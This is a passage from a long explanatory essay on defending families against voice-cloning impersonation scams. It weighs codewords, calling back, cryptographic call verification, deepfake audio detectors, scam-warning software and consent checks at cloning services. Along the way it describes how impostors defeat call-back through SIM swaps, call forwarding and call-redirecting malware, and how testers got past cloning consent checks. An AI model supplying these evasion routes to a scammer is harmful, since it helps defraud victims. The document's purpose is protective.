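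Researchers have begun to study families. *I Don't Think It's a Scam* (2026), a study of how relatives try to intervene when older people fall for fraud, cites a 2026 conference paper on voice-cloning scams among sighted families and families with blind or low-vision members. Research of this kind may therefore provide better evidence.

The closest measurements come from encrypted internet calls. Some calling apps show both people a short code, which they read aloud and compare. If someone has secretly placed himself between them, the codes won't match. *Stress Testing Social Media Authentication Ceremonies of End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which attackers succeeded 30% to 40% of the time because people compared the codes hastily. In related work, an attacker could also use software to imitate the other person's voice.

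These failures suggest that people can carry out a security check as a formality. The problem may be smaller for codewords, since a wrong phrase is easier to notice than one wrong character in a code. It could also be larger, because nothing on the screen during a family call reminds Dana to check.

The National Cybersecurity Alliance says in *Why Your Family and Coworkers Need a Safe Word* that a safe word can stop AI scams "in their tracks". It also offers an online demonstration in which visitors talk with an AI voice that may cry or yell at them. This lets people practice asking for the safe word under pressure, but it doesn't measure how many remember to ask or would still do so months later.

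### Asking on Dana's call

Scientific American advises asking for the codeword when a relative calls "in alarm or under unusual pressure", especially about money. Dana's call involves neither, so she would have no cue to ask for a codeword even if she and her brother had one and both remembered it.

LaRubbio and colleagues point out that codewords and family questions help only once the person called suspects the call, and a better clone makes suspicion less likely. Their participants nevertheless thought shared knowledge was a strong protection. CommBank's *Why scams still succeed* makes a related point about scams in general, that many feel routine and so people act without stopping to verify.

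Dana could tie the codeword to the request instead of relying on her suspicions. She and her brother would agree that whenever one of them asks for an identity number, a login code or a large sum of money, the other will ask for the word first, however ordinary the call sounds. She would not have to judge the voice, the number on the screen or the story before deciding whether to check. A brother seldom needs his sister's Social Security number, so the rule would interrupt few genuine calls.

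The rule would also make the question less awkward. If Dana asks for the word every time, she isn't accusing her brother of anything.

She would then have trouble recognising the request, because an impostor may not ask for the whole number. He could say he already has most of it from an old tax form and only wants to check the last four digits. The first five may have leaked years ago, so the rule has to cover part of a number as well.

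## Confirming through a second channel

If Dana and her brother never agreed on a codeword, she can still end the call, open his entry in her contacts and ring him. This works even if an impostor made her brother's number appear on her screen, because faking caller ID doesn't change where the phone network routes her call.

Caller ID spoofing doesn't change the records that phone companies use to deliver calls. When Dana dials her brother, the network rings the SIM card his carrier has on record for that number, and the card contains a secret key that the network checks. An impostor who typed the brother's number into calling software doesn't have that card. In *Spoofing Against Spoofing*, Wang, Delavar and colleagues (2023) therefore treat a return call as a test of who possesses the number.

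### When call-back fails

The test gives the wrong answer if the impostor has taken over the number. He may have persuaded the carrier to move it to his own SIM card (a SIM swap) or broken into SS7, the older signalling system that connects phone networks. Wang, Delavar and colleagues consider both beyond an ordinary phone scammer. That seems right for SS7, but a SIM swap mostly requires persuading a carrier's employee, and a scammer who studies families may be good at that. The brother would probably notice a SIM swap, because his phone would lose service.

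Call forwarding is harder to notice because the brother can still make calls as usual. Anyone who has his unlocked phone for a minute, or who tricks him into dialling the right code, can send his incoming calls to another number.

A thief who steals the phone can usually answer it without unlocking it, so if Dana calls, he can pick up and speak in her brother's voice. Replying to a text is harder because it normally requires unlocking the phone.

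An impostor without access to the phone or the number can claim to be on a different phone, as in one report of the Brightwell case, and give Dana a new number to call. If she calls it, she will hear the same voice and may feel reassured. Calling back works only if she uses a number she had before the call.

The real person may also fail to answer, and in a fake kidnapping the silence seems to confirm the story. Suppose, using invented figures, that one kidnapping call in 1,000 is real, a kidnapped daughter never answers her phone, and a safe one misses three calls in ten. An unanswered call then raises the chance of a real kidnapping only from one in 1,000 to about one in 300. A mother is unlikely to work this out during the call. The impostor can also call while the daughter's social media show her on a plane or a ski slope, when she is less likely to pick up.

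Finally, the impostor can try to stop the callee from hanging up, as Del Mastro's caller did. Someone else can then make the check, as long as they know what is happening and call from a phone the relative will answer. Wang, Delavar and colleagues cite a YouGov finding that nearly 90% of people don't answer unknown numbers, so the relative may well ignore a call from a stranger's phone. On some older landlines, a call also stays open for a short time after the callee hangs up if the caller stays on the line. The impostor can play a recorded dial tone and then pretend to answer whatever number the callee dials, so the callee should use another phone.

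### When Dana's own phone is the problem

Criminals in South Korea can defeat call-back by infecting the victim's phone. In *HearMeOut*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022) examined 1,017 malicious Android apps, which typically reach victims through a link in a text message, and found that 978 could redirect outgoing calls to the fraudsters. Each app redirected an average of 791 numbers, including those of banks, lenders, government offices and the national directory service, so a victim who rang directory enquiries to check a number could reach the fraudsters too. More than half of the apps covered the real call screen with a fake one showing the number the victim had dialled, and about as many played a recorded customer-service greeting.

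The researchers then tested the method on 23 people who had recently called a large Korean bank. They gave each person a phone with a similar app already installed and asked them to ring the bank about a loan. An actor with three years' experience in a bank call centre answered instead. Twenty of the 23 believed they had reached the bank, and 16 gave the actor personal information. All 20 said they trusted the call because they had entered the number themselves, and half had received scam calls before. Another 22 people used phones that warned them of the redirection, and none went on to call the actor.

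Participants were handed an infected phone, so the 87% who believed the actor (95% interval about 66% to 97%) does not account for people who would never install such an app. It does show how much people trust a call they have placed themselves. The apps in the study also worked from lists of institutions, so an impostor would have to add the number of Dana's brother, which may have become easier. Security Affairs' *New version of Android malware FakeCall redirects bank calls to scammers* reports that the malware now asks to become the phone's default calling app, which gives it control of every outgoing call. In 2022, Kim and colleagues found that Apple's iPhone software gave apps no way to redirect a call or cover the call screen. An Android user who has recently installed an app from a link can call from someone else's phone.

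### Other ways to reach him

Dana can judge any other channel by what an impostor would have to control to answer on it. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* recommends a second channel because an attacker would then need to compromise two independent channels at once. Her brother's texts, email and social media accounts are probably all open on the same phone, so they would not be independent if a thief had it unlocked.

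A text message to his saved number goes to whoever holds the number, as a call does, but it gives him time to read the question and leaves a record. A message to a social media account goes to whoever is logged in. *AI Voice Cloning* (2026), by the security company Trend Micro, describes a scam in which the criminal takes over somebody's account, copies their voice from its videos and phones the family. A relative who calls back through the account reaches the criminal, who answers in the cloned voice. Dana would then be worse off than if she hadn't checked, because she would feel sure the caller was genuine. An account that also supplied the reference recording is a poor place to confirm a call.

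Checking with another relative makes the scam much harder, because the impostor would also have to control that person's phone or have already fooled them. If a caller claims to be someone's brother, the brother's wife may know that he is sitting beside her, or that he started a new job on Monday. But she may know nothing useful about a form the caller mentions, and her belief that her husband is at work doesn't prove that he didn't call.

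A video call may not give Dana much more assurance, even though she would see her brother's face. Free programs can now replace a face in live video using a single photograph, and an impostor can plausibly run one alongside live voice conversion. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* describes a 2024 fraud in Hong Kong in which all the other participants in a video conference were deepfakes, and the target approved transfers of about $25.6 million. The account does not establish whether the fakes could answer unexpected questions. An employee listening to senior colleagues may ask very few, much as the students in the Zoom interview asked nothing about the odd voice.

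Who places the video call therefore matters more than how convincing the picture is. If Dana calls her brother's saved contact, an impostor can answer with a faked face only if he controls her brother's phone or account. If the caller starts the video call or sends her a meeting link, an impostor needs only the face-faking software. Asking the caller to turn his head or pass a hand across his face may expose a bad fake, but a picture without glitches is weak evidence that he is her brother, and it will get weaker as the software improves.

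Meeting in person rules out every impostor who relies on a cloned voice. It is slow, and impossible if her brother lives far away, but a form can usually wait a few days.

### Letting the phones check

Several research teams have tried to make phones do this check so that people don't have to remember to. The simplest version automates call-back, as in CIV, a system built by Wang, Delavar and colleagues. The callee's phone holds an incoming call, rings the displayed number and passes on a random four-digit code, which the caller's phone returns over the original call. An impostor who spoofed the number never receives the code and has one chance in 10,000 of guessing it. To avoid a charge, the callee's phone can spoof its own caller ID, putting the code where its number would normally appear, and hang up before anyone answers.

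The check took about five seconds between internet phones, 13 between landlines and 20 between mobiles, where the researchers had to work around limits in Android. Like a manual call-back, it proves that the caller controls the number, and it fails after a SIM swap. It runs only if the caller's phone signals that it supports the check. An impostor can omit that signal, and his call then arrives unchecked, like a call from anyone who hasn't installed the software.

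Cryptographic keys can tie the proof to a phone instead of a phone number. Each phone generates two linked keys, keeps the private one and gives out the public one. To test whether a caller has her brother's phone, Dana's phone sends it a random number. His phone signs the number with its private key, and hers checks the signature with his public key. The method is weakest when the keys are first exchanged, because an impostor who gets Dana's phone to store his own public key under her brother's name will pass every later check.

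In *AuthentiCall* (Reaves, Blue and colleagues, 2017), a central service confirms that each new user controls their phone number, then issues a certificate that links the number to the user's public key. When one user calls another, their phones exchange certificates and signed messages over a data connection, agree on a fresh shared key, and prove to each other that they have it. This happens before the callee answers and adds at most 1.4 seconds.

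A criminal who can tamper with the network could still wait for the check to finish and then replace the sound, so the phones also compare short summaries of the speech sent and the speech received. Networks recompress the audio, which would make an exact comparison fail on every call, but the researchers' summaries tolerate such changes. Ordinary processing changed 10% to 20% of their bits, while substituting other speech changed 48% on average. The prototype caught 99% of tampered audio and would give a typical user a false alarm about once every six years.

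*CallShield* runs its check through the sound of the call, so it needs no data connection, only a secret key that the two contacts share beforehand. Each phone alters the speech very slightly to carry 25 bits a second. In simulated phone conditions, the right caller passed 99.2% of the time on clean audio and more than 95% of the time on distorted audio, and no caller without the key passed. But the exchange took 55 seconds even when everything worked the first time. Dana could read out nine digits long before the check finished, so she would have to know to wait.

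### What people can use now

Google has built a version of this into ordinary phones with a feature called fake call detection, announced on 2 June 2026 in *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams* (Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit, 2026). When a contact calls, their phone sends a silent confirmation over RCS, an encrypted messaging system. If Dana's phone gets a call that shows her brother's number without this confirmation, her phone checks with his real phone whether that phone is making the call. If his phone replies that it isn't, Dana sees a warning to hang up.

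The second question solves the problem that CIV left open, because an impostor gains nothing by leaving out the confirmation. The feature is also on by default, so it would protect Dana on a call she had no reason to suspect. Both phones need Android 12 or later and Google's phone, contacts and messaging apps, and the feature began on Google's Pixel phones. The iPhone had no equivalent at the time, according to PhoneArena's *Google's June Android Drop is here*. Android Authority reports that Google is developing a separate caller check for Android as a whole.

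The announcement gives no figures for missed fakes or false alarms. It describes a warning only when the real phone replies, so an impostor might get through while the brother's phone is off or out of coverage. The impostor can also avoid the check by saying he has borrowed a phone, though his call then won't show the familiar number.

Apple's nearest feature, Contact Key Verification, covers messages. Apple's *Advancing iMessage security* explains that it exists to catch an attacker who breaks into the servers that hand out public keys, a method more typical of spies than scammers. Once a user turns it on, her devices check each contact's keys against a public log. She can also compare a short code with a contact to mark their contact card as verified. If that contact's account key later changes, an error appears in the conversation. Apple synchronises the key between a person's own devices,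 so buying a new iPhone doesn't trigger the error. In the Signal app, by contrast, a contact who signs in on a new phone without transferring the account triggers a warning in each of their conversations, and people may learn to ignore such warnings.

Apple's *Use Contact Key Verification on Mac* tells both people to generate the code at the same time and compare it in person or over the phone. Comparing it in person is better, since a cloned voice can read out a code. Google's Key Verifier, for Google Messages, is designed for contacts to scan a code from each other's screens.

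| System | What it checks | Status | After a SIM swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIV | Calls | Prototype | Accepts the thief |
| AuthentiCall | Calls | Prototype | Thief lacks the old key but could try to enrol again |
| CallShield | Calls | Prototype | Rejects the thief, who lacks the shared key |
| Google fake call detection | Calls between contacts | Released June 2026 | Announcement doesn't cover this |
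| Apple Contact Key Verification | iMessage | Released, off by default | Error if a verified contact's account key changes |
| Google Key Verifier | Google Messages | Announced for Android 10 and later | Contact loses verified status |

All six check a phone or an account, not a person, so a thief with the brother's unlocked phone passes every one. A locked phone is less useful to him because he normally can't call or text from it. The checks can also reject Dana's real brother. If he has left his phone at home and borrows a colleague's, he can't pass any of them, and no one will answer if Dana calls his usual number.

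### How often people check

The best available count of call-backs comes from Figueiredo and colleagues' experiment, in which 48 secretaries, 20% of the 240 participants, put off the automated caller. But some of them only suggested an email, and a secretary can politely postpone a request as part of the job. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how a sister would respond on the phone to her brother.

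There is less evidence from families. The pairs in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* favoured codewords, although calling the relative's saved number would have exposed the scam at once. They were thinking of emergencies, and a mother who believes her daughter is crying on the line may find it unbearable to hang up. Calling back may therefore be the hardest check to carry out, even though it needs the least preparation.

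### Dana hangs up

Dana's call is much easier to end than a call from a sobbing child. She can say she is busy and will call back in five minutes, without accusing anyone. Her real brother only has to wait five minutes, but an impostor has to object, and each likely objection (a dying battery, a borrowed phone, a form due at five o'clock) gives her a reason to doubt him.

When Dana rings her brother's saved number, she should ask what he called about. If she opens with "Is this about the form?", a thief holding his phone needs only to say yes. If he sounds puzzled and says he never called, the earlier call was fake. If he mentions the form himself, the caller was her brother unless somebody else has his phone or his number, and a quick message to his wife would cover most of that risk. If he doesn't pick up, Dana can leave the form until he does.

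Calling back confirms only who is asking. Dana may really be talking to her brother while he fills in a fake form from someone collecting the details of whole families. Before she reads out her number, she should ask him to send her a picture of the page that requires it.

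## Detectors and warnings during a call

Calling her brother back protects Dana only if she thinks of doing it. Other defences work during the call itself. Software can check whether a machine produced the sound, or look for a watermark, a hidden signal that some cloning programs put into their output. Dana or her phone can challenge the caller to make a sound that is hard to fake live. Software can also analyse what is said and warn her if the conversation resembles a scam.

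None of these methods identifies the caller. A test for synthetic speech would miss a human impersonator, and it would flag a real relative who lost his voice to illness and now speaks through a clone of it.

### Classifying the sound

Developers build a detector by training a neural network on many real and synthetic recordings until it gives the synthetic ones higher scores. As with voiceprint software, they must then choose a threshold. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more clones. Researchers usually compare detectors by their equal error rate, which is 50% for a detector that guesses at random.

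Wang and colleagues tested two well-known detectors on their clones of more than 7,000 speakers. AASIST had an equal error rate of 1.13% on a standard test set from 2019, but 46% on the new clones. SSL-AS, which builds on a large model of general speech, had a rate of 2.85% on a 2021 test set and 16% on the clones. Its rate was highest on clones from ElevenLabs, at 26%.

Both detectors were trained on older fakes. Most free detectors are trained on the 2019 collection, which contains speech made by programs from 2018 or earlier. These detectors learn to recognize the flaws of those programs, but newer programs have different or fewer flaws.

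Companies that sell detectors can retrain them on current clones, and the best detectors now do far better. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reproduces a leaderboard from the testing company Podonos. The test uses 4,524 short English clips, half real and half made by about 25 speech programs, and Podonos keeps the answers secret. In the release of 29 October 2026, 13 of the 28 systems were right at least 95% of the time, and the top two made three errors each. Nine of the 11 systems that anyone can download scored between 48% and 63%.

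Selvarajan and colleagues work for Neural Defend, which makes the top two detectors on the leaderboard. The company ran its detectors itself and sent Podonos the answers, as most vendors did. The real clips come from three public collections of people reading aloud, which any developer could have used in training. The leaderboard is good evidence that detectors can keep up with current cloning programs on clean recordings, but weak evidence of how well they work on a noisy phone call.

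### What a phone call does to a detector

*RTCFake* (2026), a collection of 600 hours of speech sent through real calling platforms, lists how these platforms change sound. They suppress noise, cancel echoes, compress the signal, lose parts of it in transmission, adjust the volume and fill in missing frequencies.

Some of these steps remove traces of synthesis that detectors rely on. The detector in *SONAR* (2025) uses traces at high frequencies, so it becomes less accurate when a filter removes them. Retraining it on recordings with the same narrow frequency range restored most of its accuracy.

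Other steps make genuine speech look fake. Some newer audio codecs compress speech with neural networks, which leave traces similar to those of cloning programs. A detector trained to treat these traces as a sign of fakery may flag a real message from a voice-messaging app (*Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, 2026). Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, found that detectors made more errors as codecs used less data per second. With two of the codecs, the detectors mainly got worse at recognising genuine speech. A poor connection could therefore cause a detector to flag Dana's real brother.

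In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, a classifier that used all 36 acoustic measurements had an equal error rate of 9.5%, which rose to 23.5% on audio compressed differently from its training data. The rate for a version that used only the four most robust measurements rose less, from 17.0% to 22.9%, but mostly because it started higher.

*SENTRY* (2026) reports better results for a detector designed to run during calls, with an equal error rate of 1.25% on full-range audio and 5.05% through a narrow phone channel. The two tests also used different speakers and cloning programs, so the phone channel may not account for the whole gap. Training on more realistic data can recover some of the loss. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025) reports that following its guidelines for such data improved accuracy by 57% on a real-world benchmark, and concludes that better data would help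 more than a larger model.

Podonos has made phone-quality versions of its clips but had not published results for them by the end of October 2026, so there are no phone-call scores to compare with the 99.9% scores yet. Investigators who want to trace a fake to the program that made it have a similar problem, because most research on tracing uses high-quality recordings (Klein, Tak and colleagues, 2026, *The Effect of Telephony Transmission on Source Tracing of Audio Deepfakes*).

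### False alarms when clones are rare

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if almost every call is genuine. On the Podonos clips, Pindrop's detector flagged 6.2% of real recordings and missed 3.7% of fakes. Suppose, for illustration, that one call in 10,000 uses a cloned voice. In a million calls, a detector with those error rates would catch about 96 of the 100 clones but also flag about 62,000 genuine calls, so only about one warning in 645 would be right.

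The table repeats the calculation for two better detectors, and for the 1% chance of an impostor that earlier examples assumed for Dana's call.

| Detector | Real clips flagged | Fakes missed | Warnings that are right, 1 clone in 10,000 calls | Warnings that are right, 1 clone in 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend ARCAS 290M | 0.1% | 0.0% | 9% | 91% |
| Resemble DETECT-World | 0.7% | 0.4% | 1.4% | 59% |
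| Pindrop | 6.2% | 3.7% | 0.2% | 14% |

The last two columns differ so much because the odds that a call is fake before any check matter as much as the detector. A phone could improve those odds by checking the voice only when a caller asks for money, a login code or an identity number. Few genuine calls include such a request, so the phone would wrongly flag fewer real people.

These error rates are for single clips of about five seconds. Three minutes of speech contain 36 such clips. If errors were independent, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of clips would raise at least one false alarm in 3.5% of genuine calls of that length (1 − 0.999³⁶). Errors on the same voice probably cluster, which would lower that figure. Software can also wait for several suspicious clips before it warns anyone, but Dana may have read out her number by then.

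### Looking for a watermark

A watermark detector looks for a signal that the cloning program added on purpose, so it doesn't have to guess from flaws. Wang and colleagues tested AudioSeal, a tool from Meta that adds and detects watermarks. Its detector made almost no errors on clones marked with AudioSeal (an equal error rate below 0.001%), but the rate was 84% for clones with no watermark and 86% for clones marked with a different tool.

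*Too Emotional to Be Fake?* (2026) explains that error rates above 50%, the level expected from guessing, mean a detector ranks recordings the wrong way round. Here, the genuine recordings tended to get higher watermark scores than the clones, although neither contained AudioSeal's mark. In ordinary use, the detector would probably find no watermark in either, and the clone would pass as real speech.

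A watermark shows that a particular tool made the sound, but an impostor can choose a tool that doesn't add one, so a missing watermark doesn't show that the voice is real. Rules that require cloning services to mark their output can't help against an impostor who runs a cloning program on his own computer and has altered it to leave the mark out. None of Wang and colleagues' three test conditions included a phone line, which might damage the watermark.

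### Challenging the caller

A voice-conversion program has to convert every sound the impostor makes into another person's voice almost instantly. Developers train these programs mainly on ordinary speech, so they may convert unusual sounds badly. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) proposes a system that exploits this by playing the caller a random instruction, such as to knock three times while introducing himself. The system then checks how quickly he starts, whether the recording sounds real, whether he did the task, and whether the voice matches the one that gave his name at the start.

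For a larger test in *PITCH*, Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) recorded 100 people doing 20 such tasks and used the conversion program FreeVC to turn each person's recordings into the voices of the other 99. They kept the ten tasks that worked best for automatic detection, including whispering, speaking with a hand cupped over the mouth, saying foreign words and talking over music. People and software then judged a balanced set of real and fake clips that the researchers had chosen to be hard.

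| Who decided whether a clip was fake | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, ordinary speech with no task | 52.2% |
| People, average | 72.6% |
| People who saw the software's verdict and could change their minds | 79.4% |
| People, overruled when the software was more confident | 84.5% |
| Software alone | 87.7% |

The 72.6% and 79.4% averages include the clips without a task. For the ten tasks alone, people were right about 75% of the time unaided and 81% with the software's verdict. The choice of task makes a large difference. Unaided listeners got 90% right when the speaker talked over a song with lyrics and 85% when he cupped his mouth, but only 62% when he spoke softly and 59% when he used foreign words.

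Listeners who had answered wrongly changed their answer 45% of the time when the software's verdict was right, but 30% of those who had answered correctly switched when its verdict was wrong. A short explanation of the verdict made no significant difference. The software did best on its own, but Mittal and colleagues wanted a person to keep control because nobody can recover a call that was wrongly cut off.

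Challenges can go out of date quickly. FreeVC handled six of the nine tasks that had worked against an older program in tests of the earlier system. Newer programs have since overtaken FreeVC, and Mittal and colleagues did not test commercial tools such as ElevenLabs, so the accuracy figures are probably too high for a call made today.

An impostor could also switch the software off for one sentence. A whisper contains little of the vocal-cord vibration that helps distinguish voices, so he might whisper in his own voice without Dana noticing. The identity check in *Deepfake CAPTCHA* would make this harder, but Dana has to judge by ear. Asking him to talk while a song plays in the background is a better test than asking him to whisper, since he still has to sound like her brother.

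A challenge takes about six seconds, and siblings can pass it off as a joke. But if the caller's voice breaks up, he can blame the line, and the listener will be inclined to believe him. Mittal and colleagues designed their method for call centres that can't easily ring everybody back. For calls from supposed relatives, they think calling back and asking personal questions is often enough.

### Following the words

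Some software transcribes the call and checks the words for signs of a scam, so it doesn't have to detect whether the voice is synthetic. Google previewed such a feature for Android in 2024 and has since released it on some of its own phones. In the preview, a language model running on the phone analysed the conversation. When a caller claiming to be from a bank asked the customer to move money, the screen showed a warning that banks never do this and a button to hang up.

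Legitimate calls can resemble scams. In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) cut records of 571 calls in which Korean scammers posed as prosecutors into 11,356 examples, and added as many examples in which a real police officer issued a summons. On average, three commercial language models mistook nearly half of the genuine summonses for scams (24% of all test examples, half of which were genuine). Smaller models that the researchers trained for the task made this mistake in about 2% of all examples, and the best of them was right 98% of the time. The commercial models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

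A detector is most useful if it warns the victim before any harm is done. In *Vishing-Tactics-Bench*, Lee, Sul and colleagues (2026) labelled each thing the scammer said in 5,645 synthetic Chinese calls with a tactic, such as building trust, applying pressure, asking for information or demanding money. They then trained models to predict whether a request for information or money would come in the next few turns. Their main model used both the words and the sequence of tactics so far. With the alarm set to go off in at most 10% of the scam calls that never reached a demand for money, the model gave early warning in 75% of the scam calls that moved from gathering information to asking for money.

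The combined model can also make mistakes when a scammer uses tactics in an unusual order. In one test call, the scammer first said that a gang was holding the victim's son abroad and wanted a million yuan. When he then told the victim to transfer the money at once, the combined model estimated the probability of a demand for money at 0.04, while a model that used only the words estimated it at 0.66. The combined model had learned that scammers usually work up to a demand, but this one skipped the preparation. One turn later, the combined model's estimate rose to 0.93.

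This call was chosen to show a weakness. The combined model warned at least one turn ahead in 89% of the 27 test calls that went straight to a demand for money. That was slightly more often than the model that used only the words, but 27 calls are too few to show which model is better. Still, the failure shows that in a fake kidnapping, a parent could already be on the way to the bank before the software detects the pattern.

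These systems have even less to detect in Dana's call, because the caller doesn't threaten her, claim authority, hurry her or mention money. Hardly any of the training material resembles her call either, since only 205 of the 35,340 utterances in Lee and colleagues' collection involve posing as an acquaintance. The collection also contains no legitimate calls, so nobody knows how often the models would flag a real brother's call as a scam.

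The main problem is that the impostor can say exactly what Dana's brother would say if he really were filling in the form. Software that analyses only the words can't tell the two calls apart, even with more training data. It can still recognise a request for a Social Security number. A phone could respond to every such request, however innocent it seemed, by suggesting that Dana hang up and call her brother's saved number. Like the codeword rule, this would avoid accusing anyone and would interrupt few genuine calls.

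### Whether people act on a warning

An on-screen warning is easy to miss while the phone is at someone's ear, and many blind people can't use it. Sharevski and three colleagues therefore tested spoken warnings in *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings*. They cold-called 36 legally blind and 36 sighted Americans with a recorded scam and interviewed them the next day.

A third of the participants heard no warning before the recorded call. Another third first heard that the call was probably a scam and that they should hang up. The rest heard the same warning with a reason, such as "Government agencies will never ask about your Social Security number". In each group, half the participants then heard an offer of a lower interest rate, and the other half heard that there was a legal action over their Social Security number. Both recordings asked them to press one.

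Only two of the 72 pressed one, and both were blind and had heard the longer warning about Social Security. One hit the button by accident while using a screen reader. The other wanted to waste the scammer's time so that he couldn't call "some poor little old lady down the street".

The experiment can't show that a warning reduces compliance, because nobody in the group without a warning pressed 1 either. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the warnings work. Most participants never heard the message live, because they declined the call or let it go to voicemail. Of the 24 people who got no warning, seven picked up, and all seven hung up. Of the 48 who got a warning, 19 picked up and 17 hung up. Because only seven people without a warning answered, the compliance rate without one could be anywhere from zero to about 41%.

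The study is better evidence of what people want from a warning. Most blind participants liked both spoken versions, and for the Social Security scam nobody preferred the short one alone. Most sighted participants wanted something on the screen. Several people in both groups disliked the idea of software listening to their calls, and one, a lawyer, said it would be unacceptable on calls with clients. One participant suggested recording the warning in their own voice so that scammers couldn't copy it, but scammers can now clone voices, so this would offer little protection.

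The calls came from an unknown number and played a recording, so many participants were suspicious before any warning began. A warning on Dana's call would have to overcome her brother's name on the screen and a voice she knows. It would also have to give a different reason, because the rule that government agencies may never ask for a Social Security number by phone doesn't apply to a call from her brother.

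*SCRIPTMIND* includes an experiment on warnings that arrive later in a call. Ninety-eight people listened to a scripted call from a fake prosecutor and rated their suspicion at five points. One group got no alert, another got a single warning when the caller asked for financial information, and a third saw the software's prediction of what the scammer would say next at every stage. At the request for financial information, average suspicion was 5.2 with no alert, 6.0 with the single warning and 6.3 with the predictions. At the last stage, the scores were 4.4, 5.6 and 5.7. The single warning produced most of the gain over no alert. Participants knew beforehand that the caller might be a scammer and did not have to decide whether to give anything away.

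Labels that vouch for a recording may also have little effect. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, 47 Americans marked the parts of 20 clips that sounded synthetic. About half the time, at random, a label said that the clip came from a verified source, whether or not the speech was real. Listeners marked about three percentage points more of the synthetic speech without the label, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.26). Telling some of them that a malicious group was targeting the platform made no significant difference. But all the listeners had been asked to look for fakes, so they had little reason to trust a label. Someone who sees "verified" on an ordinary call might be more easily reassured.

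A caller can also explain away a warning. Kim and colleagues describe scammers who respond to an alert about a fake prosecutor by producing forged court documents. Dana's caller could just say that his own phone gives the same warning every week. If most alerts were false, as the figures for rare clones suggest, she would have good reason to believe him. A message telling her to ring her brother back is harder for him to dismiss, because he would have to explain why she shouldn't.

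## Limiting who can clone a voice

Detectors and warnings help only after an impostor has a cloned voice and has made the call. Before that, companies can refuse to clone a voice without its owner's permission, people can make their recordings harder to copy, and lawmakers can set penalties for misusing the software.

### How cloning services check consent

The weakest consent check is a box that customers tick to confirm they have the right to clone the voice. Some companies ask for a recording of the speaker reading a consent statement. Others have the customer read a line aloud and use software to compare this live sample with the uploaded recording.

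Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, tried to clone an employee's voice with six voice-cloning services for a report published in March 2025. The researchers used publicly available audio of the employee, according to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Brookman's (2025) testimony to a US Senate subcommittee.

| Service | Consent check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | Ticked box or similar declaration | All four cloned the voice |
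| Resemble AI | Live recording | Researchers got past it by playing a recording from a computer |
| Descript | Recorded consent statement | Hard to fake without a clone from another service |

The last two results come from NBC Miami. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) also reports that the clone from Resemble AI was not compelling. The researchers tried only one person's voice, so the test can't show how often each check fails, but an impostor needs only one service that works.

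Descript's check was the best of the six, but an impostor could clone a voice on a service that requires only a ticked box, then have the clone read Descript's statement. He would have little reason to do so, because he would already have a clone.

Comparing a live sample with the uploaded recording has the same weakness, since voice-recognition software accepts most good clones. A cloning service could also check the live sample with software that detects cloned speech. The service is in a better position to do this than Dana because it can require a clean recording, and a false alarm only delays a customer.

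### What has changed since the test

ElevenLabs says that its live check, voiceCAPTCHA, prevents users of its high-fidelity tool, Professional Voice Cloning, from cloning anyone else's voice. In late November 2026, the company's *Safety* page mentioned no technical verification for its quicker kind of cloning, which needs only a short clip and which an impostor would probably choose.

Speechify now asks customers to read a script aloud. In July 2026 an advocacy group tested this check for Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared for the FTC and state attorneys general. The testers played a recording whose words didn't match the script, and Speechify accepted it. Customers could also skip the script by uploading a file and ticking a box to make a declaration, which Speechify didn't verify.

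Opening a Speechify account took only an email address. The cheapest plan with cloning cost $19 a month, billed annually at about $228. The company's website promised customers they could "clone anyone's voice in seconds". The group wants regulators to act against Speechify, so it had a motive to make the company look bad, but anyone can repeat its tests.

The testers also typed in scripts from known scams, including a tax demand and a plea from a grandchild who needed $5,000 for bail. Speechify read them all aloud. Consumer Reports recommends that services block phrases common in scams, which would have stopped these scripts.

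Such a filter would work poorly on Dana's call. It could flag the words "Social Security number", but a company recording its telephone menu might need the same words. If the impostor used live voice conversion, the service would have to transcribe his speech before it could check the words.

### Blocked voices and traceable accounts

ElevenLabs also refuses to clone certain "no-go" voices. Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me* reports that these belong to hundreds of public figures. ElevenLabs introduced the policy after a political consultant used its software for the fake Biden robocall, but journalists soon got around it, according to 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed*.

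A block like this is hard to extend to people like Dana's brother. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in 10,000 comparisons, the highest rate NIST allows for biometric logins. With 500 blocked voices, it would wrongly reject about 5% of honest customers. With a million ordinary people on the list, each new voice would match about 100 of them by chance. A stricter threshold would cause fewer false matches but would also let through more of the voices it should block.

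ElevenLabs says it can trace generated audio to the account that made it. It bans serious offenders, refers crimes to the police and offers a public tool that checks whether a clip came from its software. Tracing helps only if the account leads to a real person. In the 2025 test, Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked only for a name and an email address. Consumer Reports wants companies to collect credit card details too.

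Investigators also need the audio. Thousands of people received the Biden robocall, whereas Dana would probably have no recording of hers.

In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED to ask how many users each had banned for scams, and how many unauthorised clones each had caught before and after its software made them (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). An ElevenLabs spokesperson told Axios that the company has "a comprehensive set of safeguards", and the other companies did not immediately respond (*Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers*, 2026). Published answers to Hassan's questions are hard to find, and without such figures outsiders can't tell how many impostors the companies' checks stop.

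### Models that anyone can download

None of these checks affects an impostor who runs a cloning model on his own computer. Four of the five tools in Wang and colleagues' study were open-source. One of them, FreeVC, was available through Coqui, a company that has since shut down, but its code and trained models remain on a public website. Stricter checks by cloning companies would not disable the copies already in circulation.

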